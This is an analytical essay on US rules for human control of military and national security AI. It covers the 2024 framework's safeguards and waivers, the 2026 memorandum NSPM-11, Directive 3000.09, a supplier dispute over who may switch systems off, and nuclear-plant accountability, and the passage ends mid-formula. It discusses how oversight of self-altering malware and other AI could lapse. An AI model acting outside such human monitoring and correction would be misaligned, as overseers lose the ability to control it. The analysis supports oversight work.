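The cyber entry is also grammatically ambiguous. Its words about oversight may apply to all the activities that follow or only to the rewriting of code, and the framework did not settle which. Malware that disables a power station under an officer's supervision would be outside the entry on the first reading and inside it on the second.

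The general definition of high-impact AI could still cover a supervised tool, or an AI agent that broke into a network without using the kind of malicious software described, but the agency would have to make that determination itself. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons did not cover either case, because it excludes cyber tools. The borrowed civilian list, however, includes any cyber intrusion that law enforcement officers carry out with AI during an investigation, so the duty to apply safeguards was clearer for officers searching a suspect's computer than for a military unit releasing supervised malware abroad.

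### The safeguards

Within 180 days, agencies had to begin following a set of minimum practices before they used high-impact AI. They had to start with a written assessment of the system's purpose, its expected benefits and the ways it might fail. It was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency should not use the system. The agency also had to test the system in a realistic context, and should give it up if the tests did not show that it would work as intended.

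An independent reviewer then had to evaluate the system for its planned use, "to the extent practicable". The reviewer could work for the same agency but could not have been directly involved in developing the system. The framework suggested the agency's Chief AI Officer, who was also supposed to promote AI and remove barriers to its use. Someone with both duties may well be competent to review a system, but has a reason to want it approved.

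Agencies had to train operators in the system's limits and likely failures, and to guard against over-reliance, including automation bias. After deployment, they had to keep monitoring the system and share the results with operators. These practices help with two of the four questions about human control, information and understanding, but none of them guarantees that a person will have time to think before the system acts or the power to stop it.

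The framework's central requirement on control was to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of AI-based decisions and actions. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the framework. A careful agency could build real control under this wording. Because of the "or", though, an agency might also comply by having someone consider the system's output without watching what the system did next, or watch the system without being able to intervene.

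The loose wording has some justification, because the same sentence had to cover facial recognition, plutonium and malware, and some safety systems must act before anyone can approve the action. OMB made that argument in its 2025 memorandum, but it also required civilian agencies to provide a suitable fail-safe where practicable. The national security framework could have included the same requirement without demanding approval for every action.

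The accountability requirements were firmer. Agencies had to establish "clear human accountability" for AI-based decisions, with a way to escalate difficult cases and get approval from senior leaders. Their policies had to identify who assessed the risks at each stage and provide ways to hold developers, operators and users accountable. Each year they had to send an inventory of their high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser. They also had to set up ways to report and investigate misuse, and to update whistleblower protections so that staff could report AI that harmed safety, privacy or civil liberties.

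### Waivers

An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular AI application. The officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy staff, or other relevant officials, and could not delegate the decision. A waiver lasted up to a year and was renewable.

The officer needed a written finding, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would do one of these things:

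- increase the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations;
- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

Impeding operations is the easiest ground for a waiver to meet, since almost any check slows an urgent operation. The main restraint on waivers was disclosure. The officer had to report each one to the agency's leaders immediately, and to the department head and the national security adviser within three days, giving the reasons and the evidence. Civil liberties officers had to include every waiver in their annual reports, as far as secrecy allowed. Departments also had to publish the total number of waivers each year, but did not have to explain them. OMB's 2025 memorandum requires civilian agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, to the extent that law and policy permit.

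Waivers applied only to the minimum practices. An officer could excuse a system from realistic testing, but could not authorise a banned use or leave the system out of the inventory.

### A scheduler in a plutonium vault

Suppose a government weapons plant had wanted an AI system to decide which plutonium containers a robotic arm moves, in what order, and to which shelves. Its managers would have worked through the framework roughly as follows.

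1. **Deciding which rules apply.** If the scheduler runs on a system used for weapons work, the framework governs it. If it runs on an ordinary civilian system, OMB's guidance does. A private company's own store would be under neither. The scheduler must also count as AI, and OMB's definition leaves out software that follows only rules written by people.
2. **Checking the bans.** None applies.
3. **Classifying the use.** The scheduler manages nuclear material, so the nuclear entry applies if the managers accept the wider reading of "unintentionally weaponizable". They do not need to resolve that argument. The scheduler decides how much plutonium stands together on a shelf, which is a safety-critical function, and it controls a robot in a workplace. Both are on the borrowed list.
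4. **Writing the assessment.** The managers list the likely failures, such as placing too many containers together or losing track of one. They must also compare the scheduler with a conventional program that follows fixed spacing rules. If that program does the job as well, they will struggle to justify using AI.
5. **Testing and review.** Staff run the arm with dummy containers, including some with damaged labels. Somebody who did not help to develop the scheduler evaluates it and gives the results to the agency's AI governance board, a group of senior officials.
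6. **Preparing people.** Operators learn what the scheduler does badly. The managers name the person who answers for its moves and decide which moves need a senior manager's approval.
7. **Keeping watch.** The use goes into the annual inventory, and staff continue to monitor it and report anything unsafe.

This procedure is reasonable, and much of it would be familiar to staff at a nuclear plant. But the managers could complete every step and still give the operator a stop button that does not stop the arm, unless the assessment or the tests happened to cover that failure.

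### Malware that alters its own code

A military unit that wants malware able to alter its own code inside an adversary's network would find the same procedure harder to apply. Its system is plainly a national security system and no ban applies, so the difficulty begins with classification.

If the malware changes its own code without supervision and might behave in unintended ways as a result, the cyber entry applies. Suppose an officer follows the tool on a screen. He can see that it is running, but he cannot judge the new code and loses contact for hours at a time. The unit's lawyer could call this human oversight, since the framework did not define the term. Under the four questions, however, the officer lacks the information, the understanding and, for much of the operation, the power to control the tool. A cautious lawyer would treat the tool as unsupervised, or as high-impact under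 the general definition, because its own changes determine what it does to other people's computers.

Once the unit accepts that the tool is high-impact, it has to explain why malware with fixed code would not work as well. Testing is a more serious obstacle. The unit can run the tool on a copy of the target network, but the copy may leave out connections that nobody knows about, and the tool's code will have changed since the test. A sensible evaluator would therefore concentrate on limits that the tool cannot alter, such as which machines it may touch and when it must stop, although the framework did not require such limits. Senior leaders would probably have to approve the operation, because the framework called for their approval of uses that could harm US foreign policy interests.

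The unit also has to monitor a tool that it may be unable to reach. If it cannot, it might ask the Chief AI Officer to waive monitoring as an unacceptable impediment to a critical operation. The framework required the officer to report the waiver to the secretary of defense and the national security adviser within three days, by which time the operation could be over. It did not require their consent to the waiver, although separate rules on cyber operations might still require higher approval for the operation itself.

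### Criticism and defence

The most common objection was that agencies would judge their own conduct. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, asked experts for their reactions when the documents appeared. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, warned of intelligence agencies "grading" their own homework if they also ran the waiver process. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said that the agencies would continue to police themselves. Miller (2024) reported in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* that the Center for Democracy and Technology also thought the policy relied too much on agencies policing themselves.

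Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had advised the National Security Council, described national security AI as a "double black box" because an opaque algorithm operates inside a secret programme. She wanted agencies to justify high-impact uses to people outside them. Neither the memorandum nor the framework created a review by several agencies like the one that reportedly exists for offensive cyber operations. The memorandum also required no reports to Congress, but the framework required agencies to include waivers in their regular privacy and civil liberties reports, which go to committees of Congress under a 2007 law. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that internal watchdogs would be enough. She pointed to the Department of Homeland Security, where such offices had repeatedly been unable to check abuses because they had weak powers and lacked support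 from leaders.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, defended the framework, arguing that the documents went much further than the law required. He also liked the decision to put the detailed rules in a separate framework, which officials could update more easily than a presidential memorandum. Internal reviewers have the clearances and technical access that outsiders often lack, and the inventories and waivers at least went to the national security adviser, who was outside the agency concerned. But the adviser works for the same president as the agencies, so this check stayed within the executive branch. The objection matters more for cyber operations than for a plutonium vault, where nuclear safety rules provide another set of checks.

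Nobody could sue to enforce the framework, because both it and the memorandum state that they create no legal rights against the government. Such disclaimers are standard, and Trump's replacement memorandum contains one too. Toomey objected that people harmed by AI would receive no notice and have little recourse. The disclaimer did not abolish claims under other laws, so a farmer whose land was contaminated with plutonium could still rely on nuclear liability law. The owner of a foreign hospital disabled by American malware would probably have no comparable remedy.

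Secrecy also weakened the public reporting. Departments had to publish any categories they added to the lists of banned and high-impact uses, but could keep some of them in classified annexes. If a department published a total of five waivers, readers could not tell from that number whether any involved malware. Patel thought the fuller annual reports might prove important, but she reserved judgment because such reporting had often produced "sanitized" accounts. Governments have good reason to hide the details of a cyber operation, but not from members of Congress with the right clearances.

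Other critics thought the rules too heavy. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in the Just Security collection that competitors such as China would not respect American limits. The institute was more favourable in its own analysis, and praised the memorandum for trying to avoid both overregulation and bureaucratic delay. A defence analyst quoted in Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) said that agencies were being asked to assemble a plane while flying it. In 2026 the Trump administration blamed earlier rules for "undue bureaucracy".

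The privacy group EPIC replied in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the framework had given agencies concrete steps for protecting people's rights, and that the new memorandum had no equivalent. The two worked cases give some support to both sides. The procedure involves a lot of paperwork, but it still allows the job of supervising to go to someone who cannot do it.

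### Whether agencies carried it out

The 180-day deadline for the practices was 22 April 2025, according to Alston & Bird's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. The administration that wrote the practices had left office three months earlier.

In November 2024 the intelligence agencies disclosed interim guidance on acquiring and using general-purpose AI models, which recognised the framework's principles, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, completed a directive on AI on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president. The directive, ODNI's *ICD 505*, made a Chief AI Officer responsible for overseeing AI work in each intelligence agency and created a council of these officers to deal with governance and risk.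 The new administration kept the directive at first and made technical amendments to reflect its orders against diversity programmes, as ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records.

The guidance and the original directive both came before the deadline, so they are evidence that agencies were preparing to comply, but not that they did. They also concern the intelligence agencies, whereas a plutonium vault would normally belong to the Department of Energy and much offensive malware to the Defense Department.

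Public evidence of what any agency did after April 2025 is hard to find. The memorandum required several departments to report their progress by July of that year, but these reports went to the president. Agencies may have assessed hundreds of systems in classified files, or very few. Departments had to publish annual waiver totals, which would have been the simplest thing for an outsider to check, but these are also hard to find.

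## The 2026 presidential memorandum and the rules now in force

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced the 2024 rules. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and orders further policies. It does not list high-impact uses or mention nuclear materials or malicious software. Apart from nuclear safety law, the rules for AI in nuclear materials handling and offensive cyber operations must now come from the memorandum's general clauses, older Defense Department policies, and guidance that officials were still writing when Trump signed it.

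### The four pillars

The White House memorandum groups its policy into four "pillars". Under "adoption", agencies must identify missions where AI would help, and must give staff the most advanced models without delay. Under "adaptation", they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where commercial products do not suit the mission. "Assurance" calls for tested AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Accountability" forbids certain uses of AI and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance.

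The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This partly addresses two of the four questions about human control, whether a person has the information and the power they need. It doesn't address whether they have time to think or whether they understand what the system does badly. It also leaves open whether a person must do the monitoring and whether the correction must come before the harm. The timing matters because correcting a plutonium ledger the next morning may be soon enough, while a criticality accident can't be corrected after it happens.

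Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. This resembles the tracking condition but is weaker, because the objectives may be incomplete. A cyber tool can pursue its objective exactly and still disable a hospital if nobody told it to avoid hospitals.

The assurance clause applies to all the AI that these agencies adopt, whereas the 2024 safeguards were compulsory only for high-impact uses. Unlike those safeguards, it has no waiver procedure. But it lists qualities that a system should have and leaves the method of checking them to later guidance.

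### What commanders answer for

White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the fact sheet that accompanied the memorandum, calls accountability "a central pillar" and describes a chain of command running from the American people through the president to the soldier. The rule itself is narrower. It makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met", and "these obligations" are the ones in the two preceding sentences:

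- not to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance;
- to keep the use of AI consistent with US civil liberties, the Constitution, and the laws that protect Americans' privacy.

Under this rule, the head of the agency would be accountable if an AI system at a weapons plant listened to workers' telephone calls without legal authority. The rule would not apply if the same system put too many plutonium containers on one shelf, or if a commander's malware disabled a hospital abroad.

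Both might still be held accountable under other rules that the memorandum does not cancel, such as nuclear safety requirements or the laws of war. The change is in the rules specific to AI, where the 2024 framework's duty of accountability had covered AI-based decisions in general.

### What replaced the 2024 safeguards

Some duties in the 2024 framework have a successor in the new memorandum and others do not.

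| Duty under the 2024 framework | Successor in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Observe a list of banned uses | Bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance only |
| Classify certain uses as high-impact | None |
| Write an assessment of risks and benefits | None |
| Test in realistic conditions | Testing of all adopted AI, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| Have an independent reviewer evaluate the system | None |
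| Train operators, including on automation bias | A curriculum on what AI can and cannot do, without mention of automation bias |
| Monitor the system after deployment | The ability to monitor it, as part of controllability |
| Ensure human consideration or oversight | No general duty |
| Establish clear accountability for AI-based decisions | Accountability for the speech, bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy rules |
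| Report an annual inventory of high-impact uses | Unspecified "reporting requirements" in a later policy |
| Provide for reports of misuse and protect whistleblowers | None |

The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which covers finding and repairing malfunctions and attacks, but none of its orders uses the term. The only waivers it allows concern companies. Agencies must cancel contracts with firms whose conduct has repeatedly been inconsistent with the new policy, but an agency head may grant an exception for up to a year. The agency head has 30 days to report the exception to the White House, compared with three days for a waiver under the 2024 framework.

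The memorandum ordered a governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, and that policy could close most of the gaps in the table. Under the memorandum, the drafters should "maximize consistency" with the rules for civilian agencies, such as OMB's 2025 memorandum M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If the new policy copied the civilian rule that AI can be high-impact even under human oversight, a military unit could no longer avoid the safeguards by assigning an officer to oversee the system. The policy could also adopt the civilian requirement for a fail-safe. However, "to the extent appropriate" allows the drafters to leave out either provision.

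*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists other details due a month later: a joint strategy for managing AI risks and the standard testing methods, which officials must publish only "where appropriate".

Commentators have disagreed about how much the memorandum changed, partly because they compared it with different things. EPIC compared it with the Biden rules and concluded that it pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and removes guardrails. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compared it with Trump's own first order on AI, which told officials to end the previous administration's regulation of advanced models. By that comparison, the testing requirements looked like a move towards caution. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Defense Department's AI centre, told Breaking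 Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" and that the memorandum emphasised the right things about testing and controllability. He has a good case on aims, but the table supports EPIC on procedure, at least until the governance policy restores some of the earlier procedure.

### Directive 3000.09

In January 2023, the Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

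Its tests and technical requirements partly define that phrase. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input before continuing. The controls must clearly show which actions the system will take and which are left to the operator.

The directive also puts named senior officials behind each new autonomous weapon:

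1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.
3. If the department later makes substantial changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets that go beyond what the officials approved, both approvals start again.

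Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised defences that protect a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle alone. For the rest, anyone with access to the files should easily be able to establish who approved what. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials often refuse approval.

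None of this applies to cyber tools, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The directive does cover non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so it would probably apply to an armed drone that chose for itself which radio transmitters to jam, but it would not apply to software that disabled the same transmitters through a network.

There is a practical argument for treating the two differently. Cyber operations have separate approval procedures, and a tool that rewrites its own code could need a new senior review every time its algorithm changed substantially. But self-modification is also a concern, because the directive treats a changed algorithm as a potentially different weapon that senior officials must review again. Malware that alters itself makes such changes, possibly where nobody can see them.

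### The gap for self-directing malware

Directive 3000.09's exclusion of cyber tools mattered less while the 2024 framework required safeguards for malware that spread or altered its own code without human oversight. Trump ended that requirement when he rescinded the framework, but left the exclusion in place. He ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive, but did not tell him to extend it to cyber tools. The published AI rules therefore no longer require safeguards specifically for such malware, unless new guidance does.

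The laws of war, the approval procedures for cyber operations, and the memorandum's assurance clause still apply to such malware. The Defense Department's 2020 AI ethical principles, which the directive reproduces, also call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways, and the wording of the principles is not limited to weapons.

Suppose again that an officer supervises a self-altering tool and loses contact with it for hours. He can neither monitor nor correct it during that time, so it is not controllable in the memorandum's sense. A lawyer could reply that the clause only requires AI to be "designed to be" controllable, and that the design includes a stop command that works whenever there is a connection. The old framework had weaknesses too, but it would have sent this argument to an independent reviewer, whereas the memorandum does not assign it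 to anyone in particular.

The repeal also removed the entry on nuclear materials, but a plutonium vault is less exposed because nuclear safety rules still apply to it.

### Guidance and legislation since June 2026

Three documents that could fill the gap were due by 3 September 2026: the revised Directive 3000.09, the governance policy and a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". No public copy of a revised directive has turned up. The department may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without publishing it. An annex could contain detailed rules for malware, but the public could not read them or find out whether anyone had broken them.

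The order to revise the directive caused concern in Congress within a week. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

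Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June, according to Just Security. The Senate Armed Services Committee then included much of this material in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, the annual law that sets policy for the department. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment and adds requirements that make that standard easier to check. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The department would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

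These provisions address the four questions more fully than NSPM-11 does, particularly those on information and power. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so a later secretary could not drop it by signing a new policy. However, the office that would check the tests is in a weak position because the administration proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. The provisions also might not cover malware, depending on how the final law defines covered systems and whether lawyers treat deleting data as a "use of force".

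The House committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the department. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. This could matter for AI systems that only give advice, such as one that drafts a target list for an officer to approve. Neither version was law when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final text.

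An earlier law, the fiscal 2026 defence act, does apply. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it requires a committee of senior officials to develop policy on the risks of advanced AI, and a standard way of assessing the AI models that the department uses. Such an assessment could be useful even for a cyber tool that the weapons directive excludes, although a model can pass a general assessment and still be unsuitable for a particular operation.

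Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the department's scattered drone programmes under one senior officer. The command should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A single commander could make it clearer who answers for drones, but the command's mission covers unmanned systems and not malware.

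### Code that an AI system wrote

One new published rule, the Defense Department's instruction "Accelerated Mission Software", deals directly with accountability for AI. It took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* sets out the main requirements. Developers and their teams remain fully accountable for the security, function and integrity of code they produce with AI. They must treat such code as unverified and review it as rigorously as human-written code. A human must review and approve any change AI makes to a function critical to safety or security. The team must also record which models and versions it used, so that an investigator can trace a fault.

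This rule prevents a programmer from blaming the AI model for a bug. If the software that spaces plutonium containers has an error, the team that accepted the code must explain why. The rule works best when the team has time to read what it approves. An AI system can produce code much faster than people can check it, so a manager who demands that speed will leave her developers accountable for code they have barely seen.

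The instruction is harder to apply to malware that rewrites itself after release. The team can review the version it deploys, but not the versions the malware creates inside an adversary's network. If each of those counted as an AI-generated change to a security-critical function, the requirement for human approval would effectively forbid such malware. The instruction is more naturally read as governing software development, but then it does not cover the changes malware makes after release, when the risk from self-alteration begins.

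### Ten projects under review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Defense Department's AI projects on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main findings. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different project, about six tenets of responsible AI that the department adopted in 2021, including oversight and real-time monitoring. The projects included systems that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

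Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

The figures can't show how common these problems are across the department. The ten projects are only about 3% of the more than 300 it is building, and the answers came from people involved in the work. Some projects were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have settled its monitoring plans. Still, an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system can't say who would notice if it went wrong.

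In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI, but by February 2026 it had filled three, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets came in a memo, which has less force than a department instruction. The GAO recommended that the department address the shortage and define the oversight office's responsibilities more clearly, and the department agreed.

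### Who may switch a system off

NSPM-11 also restricts AI suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum's wording is unclear about whether the exception for approval covers only modifications. The White House fact sheet also applies it to disabling and degrading.

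The clause followed a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its Claude models. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In contract talks in February, Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. According to Klare, Hegseth replied that only the department could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. When Klare wrote in September, the dispute was in federal court and many agencies were still using Claude.

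The administration's concern is command authority. A supplier that could disable a system during a military operation would have power over the outcome without answering to elected leaders for the consequences, as commanders must. The same argument applies to a plutonium store, where losing the software that tracks the containers could itself be dangerous. A sensible plant manager would also not let a supplier change that software without notice.

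The counterargument is that a supplier's limits are a safeguard outside the chain of command and can rule out lawful uses that the supplier considers too dangerous. Without them, the department decides for itself what is acceptable, which was already the main complaint about the 2024 framework. A supplier may also be the first to discover a fault. If it learned that its model mistakes hospital networks for military ones, it would need the government's approval before making a material change to the deployed system.

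The government could accept a contract term that forbids certain uses of a system while refusing to give the supplier the technical ability to shut it down. Anthropic's demands, as Klare describes them, were only for contract terms. The memorandum makes even these demands riskier for suppliers, since agencies must cancel contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies.

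If approval can cover a shutdown, as the fact sheet suggests, an agency and its supplier could agree in advance on which faults would justify one. The agency could also name an officer whom the supplier must call. The commander would still make the final decision, and would learn of a fault from the people most likely to understand it. The memorandum does not require this. It reserves for the government the power to stop a system, but its accountability rule would not hold a commander responsible for failing to use that power unless the failure affected civil liberties or privacy, or involved one of the few uses the memorandum bans.

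## Nuclear materials: rules for plants, people and AI

By law, one organisation is responsible for everything that happens at a nuclear plant, whereas the published American rules on military AI leave it unclear who must be able to stop a cyber tool. Lawmakers assigned that responsibility for nuclear plants decades before anyone proposed letting an AI system move plutonium, so the rules that would apply to such a system are mostly about plants and people. Regulators have added principles for AI, but few binding requirements.

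### The licence holder and its staff

A nuclear licence holder has prime responsibility for safety. It cannot pass that responsibility to the supplier of a faulty valve or to the regulator that approved the plant's design, although both have their own duties. When the NRC (2000) reviewed a fatal accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, it noted that Japan and the United States both follow this principle. A licence holder whose AI system miscounts containers therefore can't excuse itself by blaming the company that trained the model.

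US weapons plants mostly operate without an NRC licence. The Department of Energy owns them, contractors run them, and the department enforces its own safety rules. The department therefore supervises the same contractors it relies on to process plutonium. The independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can recommend changes, but the energy secretary may reject them.

Some responsibility falls on named people. In a conventional American power reactor, only operators whom the NRC has individually licensed, or trainees under their supervision, may work the controls. Fuel plants can choose staff more freely, but licence applicants must describe the qualifications of key personnel, and each licence sets training requirements for people who handle the material. Work must follow written procedures that criticality specialists have reviewed. Inspectors check whether operators know and follow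 them.

Theft calls for other rules, since a qualified operator may be the thief. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, describe access to material as the main bottleneck for a group that wants to build a crude nuclear device. The most sensitive category begins at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. (Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share.)

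Plants protect such material partly with a two-person rule: nobody may be alone with it, and each person must know the work well enough to recognise when the other does something unauthorised. Staff with this access also undergo reliability screening. In the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, this includes medical and psychological assessments, drug and alcohol tests, and a yearly review by a supervisor. Screening continues after hiring because an initial background check can't reveal debt or drinking that starts later.

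Material accounting adds a record of who held which material. Each custodian signs for the material in one area of the plant, and when a container moves between areas, one custodian signs it out and another signs it in. If a later measurement does not match the ledger, the plant's managers know whom to ask first.

Software is hard to fit into these rules. A camera with an image-recognition model might detect a worker reaching for the wrong container more reliably than a bored colleague. But the two-person rule relies on a colleague who can intervene and later give evidence, and the thief may be the person who maintains the camera. Lackner and Kara also warn that attackers could use AI to falsify data and conceal their actions. This would be easier at a plant where one system both monitors the room and keeps the ledger. Lackner and Kara's project deliberately excluded weaknesses in AI systems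 that plants themselves install.

### Two unlikely changes

The main rule against criticality accidents is the double contingency principle, which says that no such accident should be possible without at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in process conditions. A mistake that operators make every month does not count as unlikely. If a single event can cause both changes, they are not independent. Because an accident would require both changes at the same time, staff have a chance to discover and correct the first before the second occurs.

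Suppose a plant stores uranium solution in a tall, thin column. So many neutrons escape through the sides that a chain reaction cannot keep going. The plant also limits how much uranium operators may handle per batch. An accident then requires both putting the solution in a wider vessel and exceeding the batch limit. The column's shape protects workers even when nobody is paying attention, but the batch limit works only while people obey it.

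The two protections can also depend on a single decision. If a supervisor mixes several batches in a wide tank to save time, both the shape of the vessel and the amount of uranium in it change, though an inspector counting safeguards on paper would still find two.

### Tokaimura, 1999

JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, ran a fuel plant at Tokaimura, about 120 km north-east of Tokyo. Its operators usually handled uranium enriched to 3–5%. In September 1999, three of them were preparing an order of uranium enriched to 18.8% for an experimental reactor called Joyo. The plant had last done this work about three years earlier. Two of the operators had never run the process, and the third had only a few months' experience. JCO had dismissed about a third of its workforce in the previous year and was under pressure to deliver on time.

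The regulator had approved a safe procedure, but JCO had been moving away from it for years. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, an account by a Japanese campaign group, traces part of the change to the customer, a state corporation called PNC. PNC wanted each 40-litre lot of solution to have a uniform concentration, so that one laboratory test, which took several days, could replace tests on ten four-litre cans. JCO first mixed the solution by pouring it between cans, then in a storage column, and finally in a precipitation tank. Of the three vessels, only the tank had a shape likely to allow a chain reaction.

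The company had written a second manual, which its manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved but its safety management division did not review. Company spokesmen later told the press that the company had not sent it to the regulator because it knew the regulator would refuse to approve it. The operators then departed from the second manual too, to save more time. When the NRC wrote its review, it was still unclear whether senior managers at the site had known.

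On 30 September, the operators used buckets to pour 2.4 kg batches into the tank until it held more than 16 kg of uranium oxide in solution. A chain reaction started and continued for about 20 hours. Hisashi Ouchi died in December and Masato Shinohara the following April. Their supervisor, who had stood farthest from the tank, survived. The uranium was enriched to less than 20%, the threshold for the most sensitive material, so a category based on the risk of theft would have understated the danger to the people in the room.

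The plant had no criticality alarm. The regulator had not required one because the licensing review had found "no possibility" of a criticality accident from malfunctions and other failures. At first it was unclear whether a chain reaction had occurred, and then whether it was still going on. Nobody told workers at a nearby lumber yard to leave until about 3 p.m., four and a half hours after the chain reaction began. Officials evacuated residents within 350 metres and told about 310,000 people to stay indoors.

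In March 2003, a court convicted six JCO employees, all of whom had pleaded guilty, of professional negligence resulting in death. According to The Japan Times' *Six JCO employees sentenced over fatal 99 nuclear accident* (2003), the judges found that they had failed to ensure proper safety training. The head of the plant, Kenzo Koshijima, received the heaviest punishment: a fine of 500,000 yen and a three-year prison sentence, suspended for five years. The other five, who were managers or field supervisors, received suspended sentences of two to three years. The court also fined the company 1 million yen, half under nuclear law and half under labour law. JCO had already lost its business licence.

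No regulator stood trial. Defence lawyers argued that poor government inspections had contributed to the accident, but the presiding judge called this "just a shift of blame". Yet the Japanese government's own investigation, whose conclusions the NRC accepted, listed inadequate oversight as one of three root causes. The regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992. After a fire and explosion at a nearby nuclear site in 1997, it considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because the company had reported no incidents.

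Nuke Info Tokyo adds that the official who reviewed the building's safety was on loan from PNC, the customer. The court called neither the PNC officer who asked for the uniform lots nor the official responsible for supervising JCO. The group campaigns on nuclear power and wanted a wider trial, but the sentencing supports its main complaint. The judges gave lighter sentences than the prosecutors had requested, partly because past and present JCO executives shared responsibility for the inadequate procedures. The six defendants were rightly held accountable because they ran the work, but the court reduced their punishment partly because of other people's failures without requiring those people to answer for them.

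The operators, the company and the regulator had also made the same mistake of treating a chain reaction at the plant as impossible, which explained the missing training and alarm. JCO appeared to have several layers of protection, but they all depended on this one assumption.

### When two checks share a fault

An AI system can create the same problem if one of its readings feeds several checks. Suppose a plant checks every transfer of uranium twice, and each check gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 transfers. If the checks are independent, both are wrong on the same transfer once in a million.

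Now suppose an AI system reads the label and weight of each container, and the human checker looks at its reading instead of at the container. If 10% of each check's failures come from a cause they share, the chance that both fail is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

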